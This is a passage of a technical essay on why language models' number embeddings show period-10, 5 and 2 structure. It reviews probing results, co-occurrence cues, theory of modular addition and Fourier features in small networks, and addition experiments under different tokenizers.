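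Kappa depends on the training method even within one architecture. Fu and colleagues trained all the altered Transformers with the Muon optimizer. With AdamW, the same Transformer reached a kappa of only 72.1% on the original text, a larger drop than limiting segments to eight numbers caused. The table therefore shows how much signal this model extracted from each version of the text, which may be less than the text contained.

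### Evenness has its own signal

On the original text, linear probes were 98% accurate for odd versus even, 87% for the last digit and 71% for n mod 5. The last digit determines n mod 5, but n mod 5 is harder to read with a linear probe because the probe needs a single weighted sum for remainder 3 that is high for numbers ending in either 3 or 8. The last-digit probe has a separate sum for each digit.

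Suppose the numbers formed ten equidistant clusters, one for each last digit, with the same random scatter in every direction. If the scatter were just large enough to give 87% accuracy for the last digit, the best linear probes would reach about 81% for odd versus even and 78% for n mod 5. The actual accuracy for odd versus even is much higher, so even numbers must have something in common beyond what numbers with the same last digit share.

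If the ten clusters also have a separate coordinate for evenness, that coordinate helps identify the last digit, so the clusters themselves can overlap more. The expected accuracy for n mod 5 then falls to about 73%, close to the observed 71%. The calculation is rough because real scatter isn't the same in every direction, but ten unordered clusters plus evenness can account for all three figures, so the figures are no reason to assume that the digits form a ring.

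Putting each number in its own segment also weakens the odd-even signal much less than the last-digit signal. Kappa for odd versus even fell from 96.1% to 85.9%, while kappa for the last digit fell by almost half.

The parity of the last digit is enough to explain the result for n mod 4. Fu and colleagues report a kappa of 34.9% and call it nontrivial, but a probe that always identifies whether a number is even or odd and guesses the rest is right half the time, which gives a kappa of 33.3%. The tens digit also affects n mod 4, but it seems to add almost nothing in this small model.

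### Words that go with certain digits

A word helps identify a number's last digit only if its association with that digit holds across many numbers. "Retirement" often appears near 65, but this doesn't help a probe classify 365 by its last digit. The patterns below do hold across many numbers, but they are illustrations, and their contributions to the embeddings are unmeasured.

Ordinal endings are the clearest case. The last digit determines the ending, as in 21st and 31st, 22nd and 142nd, or 23rd and 503rd, unless the number ends in 11, 12 or 13. Llama 3's tokenizer separates digits from letters, so "142nd" becomes "142" followed immediately by "nd". To predict "nd", the model has to represent the fact that 142 ends in 2, although its input doesn't contain the digits separately. Dates, street names and the names of regiments provide plenty of examples.

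Other patterns single out other digits:

- Shops like prices such as $49, $199 and $299, so a dollar sign is often followed by a number ending in 9.
- Ages and temperatures "in the 40s" or "in the 70s" put an "s" directly after a multiple of 10.
- Most Interstate highways in the United States run east–west if their number is even and north–south if it is odd, so "westbound" fits 80 and "northbound" fits 95.
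- Page numbers and the numbers of list items go through all ten last digits equally, while estimates of crowds mostly end in 0. A number after "page" is therefore less likely to be round than one before "people".

The last digit of one number can also help predict the last digit of another number nearby. Tables often advance in steps of ten, as in 15, 25, 35. Two percentages that add up to 100, such as 37 and 63, usually have last digits that add up to 10, so different numbers ending in 7 often appear alongside numbers ending in 3. Counting sequences such as 1, 2, 3 are less useful because they only bring together numbers of similar size.

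Roundness and evenness alone sort the last digits into four groups, which limits kappa to 33%. The model with swapped numbers stays below this limit, as PPMI and word2vec do, but the model with two-token windows exceeds it. A single neighbouring token must therefore help distinguish some digits within the even or odd group. Ordinal endings could do this because they single out 1, 2 and 3. Together with prices ending in 9, they would raise the number of groups to eight (0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9 and the remaining even digits) and the limit on kappa to 78%.

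If ordinal suffixes help carry the last-digit signal, a probe should make fewer mistakes on numbers ending in 1, 2 or 3 than on those ending in 4, 6 or 8. Researchers could also remove the suffixes from the training text and see whether this advantage disappears.

### What linguists have measured

*Hedging and rounding in numerical expressions* (2013) reports that hedges, words such as "about" that mark a number as approximate, are more common with round numbers than with others, a directly measured connection between words and last digits. This fits what Pajot and colleagues found for "about" and "exactly".

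Words that mark a number as approximate are not rare. Ariel and Levshina (2024), in *The counting principle makes number words unique*, searched the Corpus of Contemporary American English and found them with 12.1% of the numbers in speech and 5% of those in academic writing. An earlier hand count in face-to-face conversations found close to 25%. Most numbers have no such marker, but readers tend to take a round number as approximate anyway.

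How likely a number is to be round also depends on what it refers to. Woodin and Winter (2024), in *Numbers in Context*, sorted 3,600 numbers from the same American corpus by hand into quantities, positions in a sequence (such as years and pages) and identifiers (such as telephone numbers). Quantities were the most common type overall, but years dominated between 1,000 and 10,000. People can round a quantity, but a rounded page number or telephone number is wrong. Words that indicate a number's type therefore also indicate how likely it is to be round.

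All these measurements concern roundness. They help explain how a model can separate numbers ending in 0 or 5 from the rest, but not how it separates 346 from 347 or 347 from 349.

The connections can be weak and still shape an embedding, because training combines many occurrences of each number. Suppose "about" comes before 12% of the occurrences of numbers ending in 0 but only 8% of those ending in 7. One "about" is therefore weak evidence of the last digit. But if 340 and 347 each occur 10,000 times, chance shifts these percentages by only about 0.3 points, so the 4-point difference is clear. With 100 occurrences each, chance shifts them by about 3 points and could easily hide the difference. The probe should therefore identify the last digit less accurately for rare numbers, and more accurately when the embeddings are trained on more text.

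### Months without other months

Embeddings can recover the cyclic order of the months just from how often each month appears near other words. Karkada and colleagues took the co-occurrence matrix of 25,000 words from Wikipedia and set the excess co-occurrence of every pair of months to zero, as if months appeared together only as often as chance predicts. They then computed embeddings with 1,000 coordinates from the altered matrix. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products were close to the deleted co-occurrences.

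The missing information came from seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach". The months and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months. The number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, did not work as substitutes. Adding more words improved the reconstruction, and seasonal words improved it faster than random ones.

Karkada and colleagues explain this with a latent variable, a hidden quantity that affects many words at once. Here it is the time of year t. Each word i has a time t_i at which it is most common, and its probability at time t is

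P(i at time t) = P_i · (1 + g(t − t_i))

where g is positive near zero, negative far from it, and zero on average over the year. If two words depend on each other only through the season, the probability of finding both is the product of their two probabilities, averaged over the year. The terms with a single g average out, which leaves

P_ij = P_i · P_j · (1 + K(t_i − t_j))

where K is the average of g(t − t_i) · g(t − t_j). The excess co-occurrence therefore depends only on the time between the words' seasons, which is the symmetry that produces a circle.

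The same model explains why the circle survives when the months' co-occurrences are deleted. The deletion changes only 144 entries of the matrix, while the eigenvalues that belong to the season grow with the number of seasonal words. With enough seasonal words, the deletion hardly affects the leading eigenvectors. The circle's survival also depends on the embeddings having only 1,000 coordinates, so that they mostly keep the broad pattern that all the seasonal words share. With 25,000 coordinates, they would have room to reproduce the deleted entries as zeros.

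### What could be the season of a last digit?

The closest counterpart to this test is isolating single numbers, which reduced the last-digit kappa from 85.4% to 45.0%. The two results aren't directly comparable, because isolation also removes words and an ordered circle isn't the same as a readable digit. But there is reason to expect numbers to be less robust than months. The months are only twelve words in a large seasonal vocabulary, while deleting the co-occurrences among a thousand number tokens would change a million entries. A very large number of other words would have to depend on the last digit to make up for that.

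It's hard to think of a hidden variable that would have this effect. In winter, people write more about snow, heating and skis, but the rest of an article about a village stays the same whether the village has 346 inhabitants or 347.

The best candidate for the source of the last-digit signal is whether the writer is estimating or reporting an exact figure. This affects words such as "roughly" and "exactly" as well as the choice between 350 and 347. But it has only two states, so it adds only one coordinate to the embeddings, with round numbers towards one end and all others towards the other. Prices, ordinals and highways each have their own variable, which also affects only some of the digits. Together, several such variables could make most last digits readable from the embeddings without arranging them in numerical order, with 3 between 2 and 4.

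A ring would require a variable that cycles through ten states. A year's position within its decade comes closest. Writers call 1991 the early nineties and 1998 the late nineties, and the cycle restarts after 1999. Llama 3's tokenizer, however, splits 1991 into "199" and "1", so these words would mainly affect the single-digit tokens and do little to make the representations of 341 and 351 more similar.

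The test on months could be repeated on numbers with almost no changes. Researchers would set all co-occurrences between number tokens to zero, compute embeddings from the rest of the matrix, and probe them for the last digit. Unlike isolation, this would not shorten each number's context.

### The digits become readable gradually

Fu and colleagues also tracked the Fourier power and the probe accuracy as the Transformer trained on the original text. At periods 2, 5 and 10, both rose smoothly from the start. They attribute this to the variety of the text, which keeps supplying new combinations of words and numbers, so there is never a small, fixed set of examples for the model to memorize first.

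We would also expect this if many weak connections add up. Common numbers should then become readable earlier than rare ones, because their occurrences accumulate faster. The curves can't confirm this, because they average over a thousand numbers, and an average can rise smoothly even if each number becomes readable suddenly. Separate curves for common and rare numbers would show whether the common ones become readable first.

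## Why does gradient descent find sines and cosines on cyclic tasks?

Ordinary text has no obvious pattern that would arrange the ten possible last digits in a ring. Small networks trained on modular arithmetic, such as addition modulo 10, develop waves and rings even though their training data contains no text and every number is equally common in it. The waves must therefore come from the task and from how gradient descent solves it.

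### Addition as rotation

A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the same set. The operation must be associative, one element (the identity) must leave all others unchanged, and every element needs an inverse that undoes it. The digits 0 to 9 form a group under addition modulo 10. The identity is 0, and the inverse of 3 is 7, because 3 + 7 = 0 modulo 10. This group is cyclic because repeatedly adding 1 goes through every element and returns to the start.

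A representation assigns an invertible matrix ρ(n) to each element n, so that combining elements corresponds to multiplying matrices: ρ(m + n) = ρ(m) · ρ(n). It is irreducible if its matrices can't all be broken down into the same smaller blocks. For a cyclic group, these smallest blocks are single complex numbers, and they are easy to find. If ρ(1) = z, then ρ(n) = zⁿ. Adding 1 ten times leads back to 0, so z¹⁰ must be 1. This leaves ten possibilities, one for each k from 0 to 9:

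ρ_k(n) = exp(2πi·kn/10)

These are the waves of the discrete Fourier transform, with a cosine as the real part and a sine as the imaginary part. Shifting such a wave by c only multiplies it by a constant:

ρ_k(n + c) = exp(2πi·kc/10) · ρ_k(n)

Multiplying by this constant rotates a point by 36° · kc, so adding c is a rotation by that angle. The waves k and 10 − k rotate by the same angle in opposite directions, and k = 0 doesn't rotate, which leaves five different frequencies for real-valued weights. The table shows 7 + 5 modulo 10 at each frequency.

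| k | Period | Angle of 7 | Angle of 5 | Total | Digits at this angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | 2, 7 |
| 3 | 10/3 | 36° | 180° | 216° | 2 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 288° | 0° | 288° | 2, 7 |
| 5 | 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 |

Period 10 or period 10/3 is enough by itself to determine the answer. Period 5 narrows the answer to 2 or 7, and period 2 then rules out 7. With a prime modulus, any nonzero frequency is enough by itself.

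In some groups, such as the shuffles of a deck of cards, the order in which elements are combined matters. These groups also have irreducible representations made of larger matrices.

### How a small network adds

*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found that a one-layer Transformer that had learned addition modulo 113 placed the numbers on circles and added them by rotation. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended this to other groups. Its networks turned the two inputs into matrices of an irreducible representation and multiplied them.

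Most of the theory since then concerns an even simpler network with one hidden layer. Its inputs are one-hot, meaning that each number has its own input, which is 1 when that number is present and 0 otherwise. A neuron has a weight u(a) for the first number, v(b) for the second and w(c) for each possible answer. It adds the following to the score of answer c:

(u(a) + v(b))² · w(c)

Suppose u and v are cosines of the same frequency, with angle A for the first number and B for the second. The square contains 2 · cos A · cos B, which equals cos(A + B) + cos(A − B), so the neuron's output includes a wave that depends on the sum. If w is also a cosine of this frequency, and its phase is the sum of the phases of u and v, the score contains the term

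½ · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where p is the modulus. This term is largest when c is the correct answer. The neuron also adds unwanted terms, but most of them depend on its phases and cancel across neurons with different phases.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this structure in a 512-neuron network they trained on addition modulo 23. Each neuron had a single frequency, and together they covered all eleven possible frequencies. The eleven cosines all equal 1 at the correct answer and mostly cancel elsewhere. For inputs a and b, the scores also have two side peaks, half as high as the main one, at 2a and 2b, because this network uses the same weights for both inputs. For 7 + 5, the main peak is at 12 and the side peaks are at 14 and 10.

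Their network used ReLU (which sets negative values to zero) instead of squaring. When they replaced ReLU with other functions after training, accuracy stayed at 100% with x² or |x| but fell to about 4%, the level of guessing, with x or x³. The network therefore relies on the part of ReLU that treats positive and negative values alike, which works much like squaring.

### Why each neuron has one frequency

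Cosines are not the only solution to modular addition. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, construct weights that solve it with many frequencies in each neuron. To see why training avoids these weights, we can calculate how much one neuron raises the correct answer's score above the average score of all answers, averaged over all pairs of numbers.

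Expanding the square gives u(a)², v(b)² and 2u(a)v(b). The first two contribute nothing. For a fixed a, the correct answer a + b runs through all possible answers as b varies, so u(a)² raises the correct answer's score exactly as much as the average score. Only the product 2u(a)v(b) is left. With û for the Fourier transform of u (without the factor 1/√N), and similarly for v and w, the neuron's average contribution is

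(2/p³) · Σ û(k) · v̂(k) · ŵ(−k)

where k runs from 1 to p − 1. Each term involves only one frequency, because a shift multiplies each wave by a constant and never turns it into a different wave.

Suppose the total length of the weights is fixed, and u, v and w all have amplitude r_k at frequency k. The sum of r_k² is then fixed, and the neuron's contribution is proportional to the sum of r_k³. If the sum of r_k² is 1, the sum of r_k³ is 1 for a single frequency, 2 · (1/√2)³ = 0.71 for two frequencies of equal amplitude, and 0.32 for ten. A neuron therefore contributes the most for a given weight length when it has a single frequency.

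This doesn't yet show that a whole network of such neurons is best, because a network must get every pair right, not just do well on average. Morwani and colleagues prove this for the margin, which is the correct answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer, on the pair where that lead is smallest. The proof has three steps:

1. Replace the highest wrong score with the average wrong score and weight all pairs equally. The margin can only grow, and it becomes a sum over neurons.
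2. Maximize each neuron separately, which gives single-frequency cosines with matching phases.
3. Combine such neurons so that all pairs have the same lead and all wrong answers have the same score. The average wrong score is then also the highest, so the replacement in the first step made no difference.

They also show that every frequency must appear in at least one neuron. The theorem requires a prime modulus p above 2, at least 4(p − 1) neurons, and weight size measured by cubing the length of each neuron's weight vector and adding up the results. In their experiments with this measure, nearly all of each neuron's power was at one frequency. The share was about 90% with ReLU and the usual sum of squared weights, which the theorem doesn't cover.

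Wei and colleagues (2019) linked margins to training by showing that if the loss includes a penalty on large weights, its best solutions approach the largest possible margin as the penalty shrinks to zero. But gradient descent doesn't always reach the best solution, so the theorem doesn't prove that training leads to cosines.

### The argument from invariance

*Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) shows that invariance under a finite group can force a network's weights to recover the group's Fourier transform.

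For example, suppose a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs with complex weights and outputs only the size of the result, and that shifting all the inputs one place round a cycle never changes the output. Shifting the inputs is equivalent to shifting the weights in the opposite direction, so the shifted weights must give the same output as the originals for every input. The two sets of weights can therefore differ only by a constant factor of size 1. Only the waves ρ_k change by just such a factor when shifted, so the weights must form one of these waves.

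This argument applies to any invariant network, regardless of how it was trained. Modular addition has a similar invariance, since 7 + 5 has the same answer as 8 + 4. But the network that He and colleagues trained on addition modulo 23 is only partly invariant. The side peaks for 7 + 5 are at 14 and 10, while those for 8 + 4 are at 16 and 8. Its individual neurons also respond differently to the two pairs. Only the main peak stays in the same place, so invariance explains this network less precisely than the calculation for one neuron does.

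### From random weights to a single wave

He and colleagues analyze training using gradient flow, an idealized version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If all weights start very small, the network at first gives every answer nearly the same probability. Reducing the loss is then equivalent to raising the average lead of the correct answer, so gradient descent increases the sum of triple products from the start. At this stage, the neurons don't affect each other, and neither do the frequencies within a neuron.

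For one frequency in one neuron, let α be the amplitude of the input weights, β the amplitude of the output weights, and D the difference between the output phase and the phase it should have. Their rates of change are approximately

α′ = 2p · αβ · cos D

β′ = p · α² · cos D

D′ = −p · (4β + α²/β) · sin D

(The paper has a minus sign inside the last bracket, but its equations for the two separate phases give a plus.) D shrinks towards zero, so the phases come to match. Meanwhile, the amplitudes grow faster the larger they are.

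This growth turns small differences into large ones. If two frequencies have matching phases and start with α² = 2β², the equations preserve that relation, and the second equation becomes β′ = 2pβ². If β starts at 0.020 for one frequency and 0.016 for the other, the ratio between them rises from 1.25 to 3.5 by the time the first has grown tenfold, and to 26 by the time it has grown a hundredfold. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine which frequency comes to dominate a neuron. Their main theorems cover only neurons that start with a single frequency, and a corollary extends the analysis to several.

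*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction and proves a result for every finite group. From random starting weights, each neuron converges with probability one to a single irreducible representation and its mirror image. For a cyclic group, this pair corresponds to a single frequency, such as k and 10 − k in the group of order 10.

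The proof covers every point where training could stop. Some can be reached only from starting weights that a random start has zero probability of hitting. At any other point that mixes several representations, a small change in the weights can still increase the sum of triple products. For example, at an equal mixture of two frequencies, any small imbalance between them grows. Gradient flow from a random start almost never ends at such a point, which leaves only the points with a single representation.

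The theorem applies to an approximate loss that is accurate while the network's scores are small. For any fixed training time, the training paths under the true and approximate losses stay close if the scores start small enough. Each neuron's weights also keep a fixed length while their directions change, and a separate stage of training scales up the scores afterwards.

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a squared-error loss. In Tian's account, the output layer first fits the data as well as it can with random hidden neurons. The training signal that reaches each hidden neuron then approximately increases a quantity Tian calls energy. Each answer has a total, which is the neuron's activation summed over all pairs with that answer, and the energy is the sum of the squared differences between these totals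 and their average. A neuron has high energy if its activation helps distinguish the answers.

The network needs a nonlinear function such as squaring because a neuron that only added u(a) and v(b) would have zero energy. Among the pairs that add up to 2 modulo 10, every digit occurs once as the first number and once as the second. The same is true of every other answer, so the neuron's total would be the same for all ten. Tian proves that with squaring, every local maximum of the energy is a single irreducible representation. Once some neurons have learned certain frequencies, the energy for the remaining neurons has maxima only at the frequencies not yet learned, which explains how a network learns them all.

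### Strong input frequencies come first

In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) allow inputs that aren't one-hot. They represent the number *a* by shifting a template, which is a list of *p* values, by *a* places. A one-hot input is the special case in which the template has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

Their method approximates training from very small weights as a repeated cycle of two steps. In the first step, the neurons whose weights are still close to zero change direction while the loss hardly changes. In the second, some of these neurons grow quickly and lower the loss until they can reduce it no further. The remaining neurons then adjust to the error that is left. For modular addition, the neurons that grow together share one frequency, so the network learns one frequency per cycle.

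The network learns the strongest frequency in the input first, because the triple product for frequency k now also contains the cube of the template's amplitude at k. In one experiment with modulus 20, the template had three frequencies with periods of 20, 20/3 and 4 and amplitudes of 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned them in that order. According to the theory, learning the first removes 76% of the loss and learning the second removes another 19%. Other things being equal, halving a frequency's amplitude multiplies the estimated time before the network learns it by eight.

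Kunin and colleagues prove that their scheme matches gradient flow for a much simpler type of linear network. They have no such proof for modular addition, but the two match closely in simulations. The table compares the results proved in each analysis.

| Analysis | What it proves | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Morwani and colleagues | The form of the best weights | Squaring; special measure of weight size; prime modulus |
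| Marchetti and colleagues | The form of the weights in an invariant network | The network must already be invariant |
| He and colleagues on modular addition | The early course of gradient flow | Squaring; very small weights; prime modulus |
| He and colleagues on groups | Where gradient flow ends | Squaring; approximate loss; weights of fixed length |
| Tian | The maxima of a quantity that training approximately increases | Squaring; output layer learns first |
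| Kunin and colleagues | The order of frequencies in an approximation of gradient flow | Squaring; vanishingly small starting weights |

### Why the theory gives no preferred period

A network with one-hot inputs and random starting weights must be equally likely to learn many different frequencies. Multiplying every number by 3 modulo 10 relabels the digits 0 to 9 as 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4 and 7. This preserves the addition table, because if a + b = c, then 3a + 3b = 3c. Nothing in the network's inputs or the distribution of its starting weights favours either labelling. A wave with k = 1 in the new labels has k = 3 in the old ones, so the network must learn both frequencies equally often.

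For modulus 113, multiplications of this kind can turn any frequency into any other, so all 56 are equally likely. Which ones a given neuron learns depends on its random initialization. None has a period of exactly 10; the nearest are 113/11 ≈ 10.3 and 113/12 ≈ 9.4.

For modulus 10, the argument implies that periods 10 and 10/3 are equally likely, as are periods 5 and 2.5. Training on the digits' addition table therefore can't explain why GPT-2-XL has a strong component at period 10 but not at 10/3.

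The argument doesn't establish how common period 2 is compared with the others. Tian finds that for an even modulus, the wave that alternates between even and odd numbers has twice the energy of any other. But higher energy doesn't make a representation more common. In their work on groups, He and colleagues observed that neurons more often settled on representations with larger matrices, despite their lower energy, because random starting weights give them a larger initial share. The period-2 wave has no separate sine component, so it tends to start out smaller than the others, which works against the effect of its higher energy. He and colleagues prove that all frequencies are equally common for odd moduli, and they list the even case among the open problems.

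The choice of modulus matters much more. A network that learned to add the numbers 0 to 999 modulo 1000 could use 500 frequencies, of which only five belong to the harmonic series of 10. If all 500 frequencies were about equally likely, only around 1% of the neurons would have one of these five.

The task can change this. If the network has to give only the last digit of the sum, its output weights are the same for any two answers that differ by 10, so ŵ(k) is zero except at period 10 and its harmonics. All other triple products vanish, and only these five frequencies can grow. The input can also determine the period, as the experiments with templates show. If number embeddings already had strong peaks from text, training on a cyclic task should develop those frequencies first. In both cases, the features are sines and cosines because of gradient descent, but the task or the data sets their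 period.

### A ring may be visible only in single neurons

These results seem to explain the circular shape directly, because a cosine and a sine of the same frequency place the numbers on a circle. But the circles are hidden in a network that has learned all frequencies equally.

The input weights of all the neurons for a number a are in effect its embedding. If every frequency has the same total strength and the phases are evenly spread, the dot product of the embeddings of a and b is proportional to

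Σ cos(2πk(a − b)/p)

where k runs from 1 to (p − 1)/2. For an odd modulus, this sum is (p − 1)/2 if a = b and −1/2 for every other pair. All the numbers are therefore equally far apart, like the ten unordered clusters that co-occurrence can produce, so the distances favour no particular ring.

The waves still matter because squaring acts on each neuron separately. If we rotated all the embeddings together, the distances between numbers would stay the same, but each neuron would receive a mixture of frequencies. Researchers therefore need to look at individual neurons or change the network's hidden states, not just measure distances, to find out whether a network uses circles. The distances show a ring only if some frequencies are stronger than others.

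The same point limits what the theory implies for language models. A coordinate of a token embedding doesn't pass through a nonlinear function of its own, so there is no reason for it to hold a single frequency. The theory applies more naturally to neurons in the MLPs, which is consistent with the period-10 neurons that Teplica found in Distil-GPT2.

### When training memorizes instead

Most of the theorems assume the network sees every possible pair during training. With fewer pairs, it can memorize the answers instead. When He and colleagues trained their network for modular addition, they used 75% of the pairs and weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights. The network first memorized the training pairs with several frequencies in each neuron. Later, weight decay removed the weaker frequencies and the loss on unseen pairs fell sharply. This delayed success on new examples is called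 grokking.

Tian proves that, for modulus M, a number of random pairs proportional to M · log M is enough to preserve the maxima that correspond to single frequencies. That share of all M² pairs shrinks as M grows. Near the limit, the outcome can depend on the size of the training steps. With 3,225 of the 16,129 pairs for modulus 127, training with the Adam optimizer produced waves at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002. At 0.005, it produced a solution that failed on new pairs, although that solution had much higher energy.

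Language models are also much further from the theorems' assumptions than any of these networks. They have many layers, their text contains only some of the possible sums, and common numbers appear in far more of those sums than rare ones. Some tasks in text wrap round, such as working out the time five hours after ten o'clock. Ordinary addition doesn't, since 10 + 5 is 15, not 3, so none of these theorems covers it directly.

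## Does learning addition produce the same periods?

A tokenizer that splits long numbers into pieces can introduce wrapping, which ordinary sums don't have. Each piece of the answer can overflow and carry into the piece before it. Whether learning addition leads to periods of 10, 5 and 2 may therefore depend on the tokenizer.

### Sums with one token per number

Zhou and colleagues made the first relevant comparison in 2024. Their problems added two numbers from 0 to 260, so every number, including the sum, was a single GPT-2 token. They trained GPT-2-XL on 27,400 of these problems, once from its pretrained weights and once from random weights, and tested both models on unseen problems. The pretrained model reached 99.74% accuracy after 50 passes through the training problems. The model trained from random weights reached 94.44% after 500 passes and had no peaks at short periods, either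 in its embeddings or in what its layers contributed to the answer.

The two models also seem to add differently. The model trained from scratch was never off by more than 2, so it apparently learned to estimate the sum very closely without working out the last digit separately. The pretrained model combines a rougher estimate with the last digit. For 15 + 93, waves with long periods favour numbers near 108, and waves with short periods favour numbers that end in 8. When Zhou and colleagues removed the long waves from the MLP outputs, accuracy fell to 36% and the model made errors of 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still correct. When they removed the short waves from the attention outputs, accuracy fell to 78% and the errors were smaller than 6.

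A period of 10 is therefore useful for ordinary addition, but training on these sums alone didn't produce it. The pretrained model had already learned it from text.

To test whether the embeddings caused the difference, Zhou and colleagues first trained GPT-2-small on the sums from scratch, and it reached only 53.95% accuracy. They then trained it with pretrained embeddings, which they kept fixed, and random initial weights in all other layers. The model learned much faster and reached 100% accuracy with all five random seeds.

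This shows that the pretrained embeddings contain what the small model was missing, but the periodic part may not be what matters, because the same embeddings also encode the size of each number. A sharper test would use fixed embeddings from a model trained on text with randomly replaced numbers. Those embeddings have the peaks, but the digits can't be read from them. If they didn't help, the peaks alone would not be enough. The benefit probably isn't specific to GPT-2's embeddings, since Štefánik and colleagues found that number representations are largely interchangeable between model families.

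### Any period works until the answer wraps

Single-token sums don't favour a period of 10. The angle of n on a circle of period P is 360° · n/P, so the angles of two numbers always add up to the angle of their sum, even if P isn't a whole number. For example, 347 + 286 = 633. On a circle of period 10, 347 lies at 252° and 286 at 216°. These angles add up to 468°, which is equivalent to 108°, where the numbers ending in 3 lie. A circle of period 7 works just as well. The remainders of 347 and 286 are 4 and 6, which add up to 3 modulo 7, and 633 also leaves a remainder of 3.

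A network that adds by rotation can therefore use any periods that together distinguish the possible answers. Fu and colleagues similarly note that when no sum exceeds 999, the training examples fit addition modulo 1000 and modulo 1111 equally well.

Now take 451847 + 120286 = 572133, with three digits per token:

451·847 + 120·286 = 572·133

The last two tokens add up to 1133, so the answer ends in 133 and 1 is carried into the sum 451 + 120 + 1 = 572. (The model has to write 572 first, so it needs to know the carry before it writes 133.) With a, b and c for the tokens at one position, and γ for a carry of 0 or 1 from the position to the right, the rule is

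c = (a + b + γ) mod 1000

Period 7 no longer works, because the answer drops 1000 whenever it overflows. For example, 847 + 286 becomes 133. Dividing 847 and 286 by 7 leaves remainders of 0 and 6, so the answer should leave a remainder of 6, but 133 is a multiple of 7. A wave gives the right result only if it completes a whole number of cycles over 1000 numbers, as a wave with period 10 does.

### Nine digits compared with three

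Fu and colleagues tested both cases by training 300-million-parameter Transformers from random weights, only on addition, for three billion tokens. They computed the loss only on the answer. In one version, the numbers being added had one to nine digits, so most took up several tokens. In the other, sums went up to only 999, and every number was a single token.

After training on addition with numbers of up to nine digits, the embeddings had sharp spectral peaks at period 10 and its harmonics, and linear probes for n mod 2, n mod 5 and n mod 10 were nearly perfect. The Muon and AdamW optimizers produced almost identical spectra. A circular probe predicted the last digit correctly for 84% of held-out numbers. This is consistent with the digits lying on a ring, but ten unordered clusters could give the same result. Testing a probe that arranges the digits in the order given by period 10/3 would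 help distinguish these explanations, because unordered clusters should fit that ring equally well.

With single-token numbers, the result depended on the optimizer and the random seed. Muon produced peaks at frequencies unrelated to period 10. With AdamW, one model memorized its training examples and began to solve new sums only after 1.6 to 2 billion tokens, while another never did. The linear probes stayed near chance throughout, and the circular probe was right 11% of the time, about as often as guessing.

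This agrees with what Zhou and colleagues found for GPT-2-XL, whose sums also fitted into single tokens. But besides wrapping, the two versions differ in how often a model sees the same problem. Only about 500,000 pairs of numbers have a sum up to 999, and the model saw each training pair around a thousand times, so memorizing them is a workable strategy. With nine digits, there are so many possible problems that a model hardly ever sees a long one twice.

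Another experiment avoids this problem by using the same kind of sums with two different tokenizers. Fu and colleagues trained models on numbers of up to six digits. One tokenizer split the numbers into three-digit chunks, and the other kept most of them whole. Only the model with three-digit chunks developed the peaks and the readable residues.

Both models had a practically unlimited supply of problems, so repetition can't explain the difference. But a tokenizer that keeps six-digit numbers whole needs about a thousand times as many number tokens, so each appears far less often in training. That model may have had too few examples of each number to learn much about it. A cleaner comparison would keep the same thousand single-token numbers and the same number of examples, and change only the task, from a + b to the last digit of a + b. The theory of modular addition predicts that the five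 frequencies in the harmonic series of 10 would then appear.

### Wrapping at 1000 doesn't single out ten

Fu and colleagues explain the result for nine-digit sums by noting that each token of the answer is a sum modulo 1000 and that their models use the same embeddings for input and output. They argue that the embeddings therefore have to distinguish the residues modulo 1000, which requires a high Φ₁₀₀₀, the total power at period 1000 and its harmonics. They conclude that there must also be power at every period that divides 1000, including 10, 5 and 2.

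The last step doesn't follow. For the numbers 0 to 999, the harmonics of period 1000 are all the nonzero frequencies in the spectrum, so a high Φ₁₀₀₀ only means that the embeddings differ from each other. A single wave with a period of 1000 gives a high Φ₁₀₀₀ but has no power at period 10.

Experiments with explicit modular addition also suggest that wrapping at 1000 isn't enough to lead both optimizers to the same peaks. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) reports that a one-layer Transformer learned only a few frequencies, which varied with the random seed. If a network picked ten of the 500 frequencies for modulus 1000 at random, it would have about a one in ten chance of including any from the harmonic series of 10.

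One candidate is the direction in which the tokenizer splits numbers. The formula for c assumes chunks that start from the right, but Llama 3's tokenizer, which Fu and colleagues used for their language models, starts from the left. *IGC* (2025), which proposes building a calculator into Llama 3.1 8B, confirms that this model's tokenizer does the same . If the addition models read their numbers this way, many answers wrap at 10 or 100 instead of 1000:

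| Sum | Tokens, split from the left | Last token of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 347 + 286 = 633 | 347 + 286 = 633 | 347 + 286, without wrapping |
| 451847 + 120286 = 572133 | 451·847 + 120·286 = 572·133 | (847 + 286) mod 1000 |
| 11847 + 286 = 12133 | 118·47 + 286 = 121·33 | (47 + 86) mod 100 |
| 1847 + 286 = 2133 | 184·7 + 286 = 213·3 | (7 + 6) mod 10 |

In the last row, the model has to split the token "286" into 28 and 6, and add the 6 to the 7 and the 28 to the 184. This directly rewards embeddings that make the last digit easy to read. Because the final token wraps at 10, only the harmonic series of 10 can help predict that token.

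Such cases would be common. If each number is equally likely to have any length from one to nine digits, roughly a quarter of the answers have four, seven or ten digits and therefore end in a single-digit token. Fewer than a third of the problems fit the formula with chunks from the right, because that requires both numbers and the answer to have one, two, three, six or nine digits.

This explanation is untested. One test would be to pad every number to nine digits with leading zeros and keep every answer within nine digits. All tokens would then line up and wrap at 1000, so if the explanation is right, the peaks at periods 10, 5 and 2 should weaken or start to vary between seeds.

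### Addition in bases 10, 15 and 16

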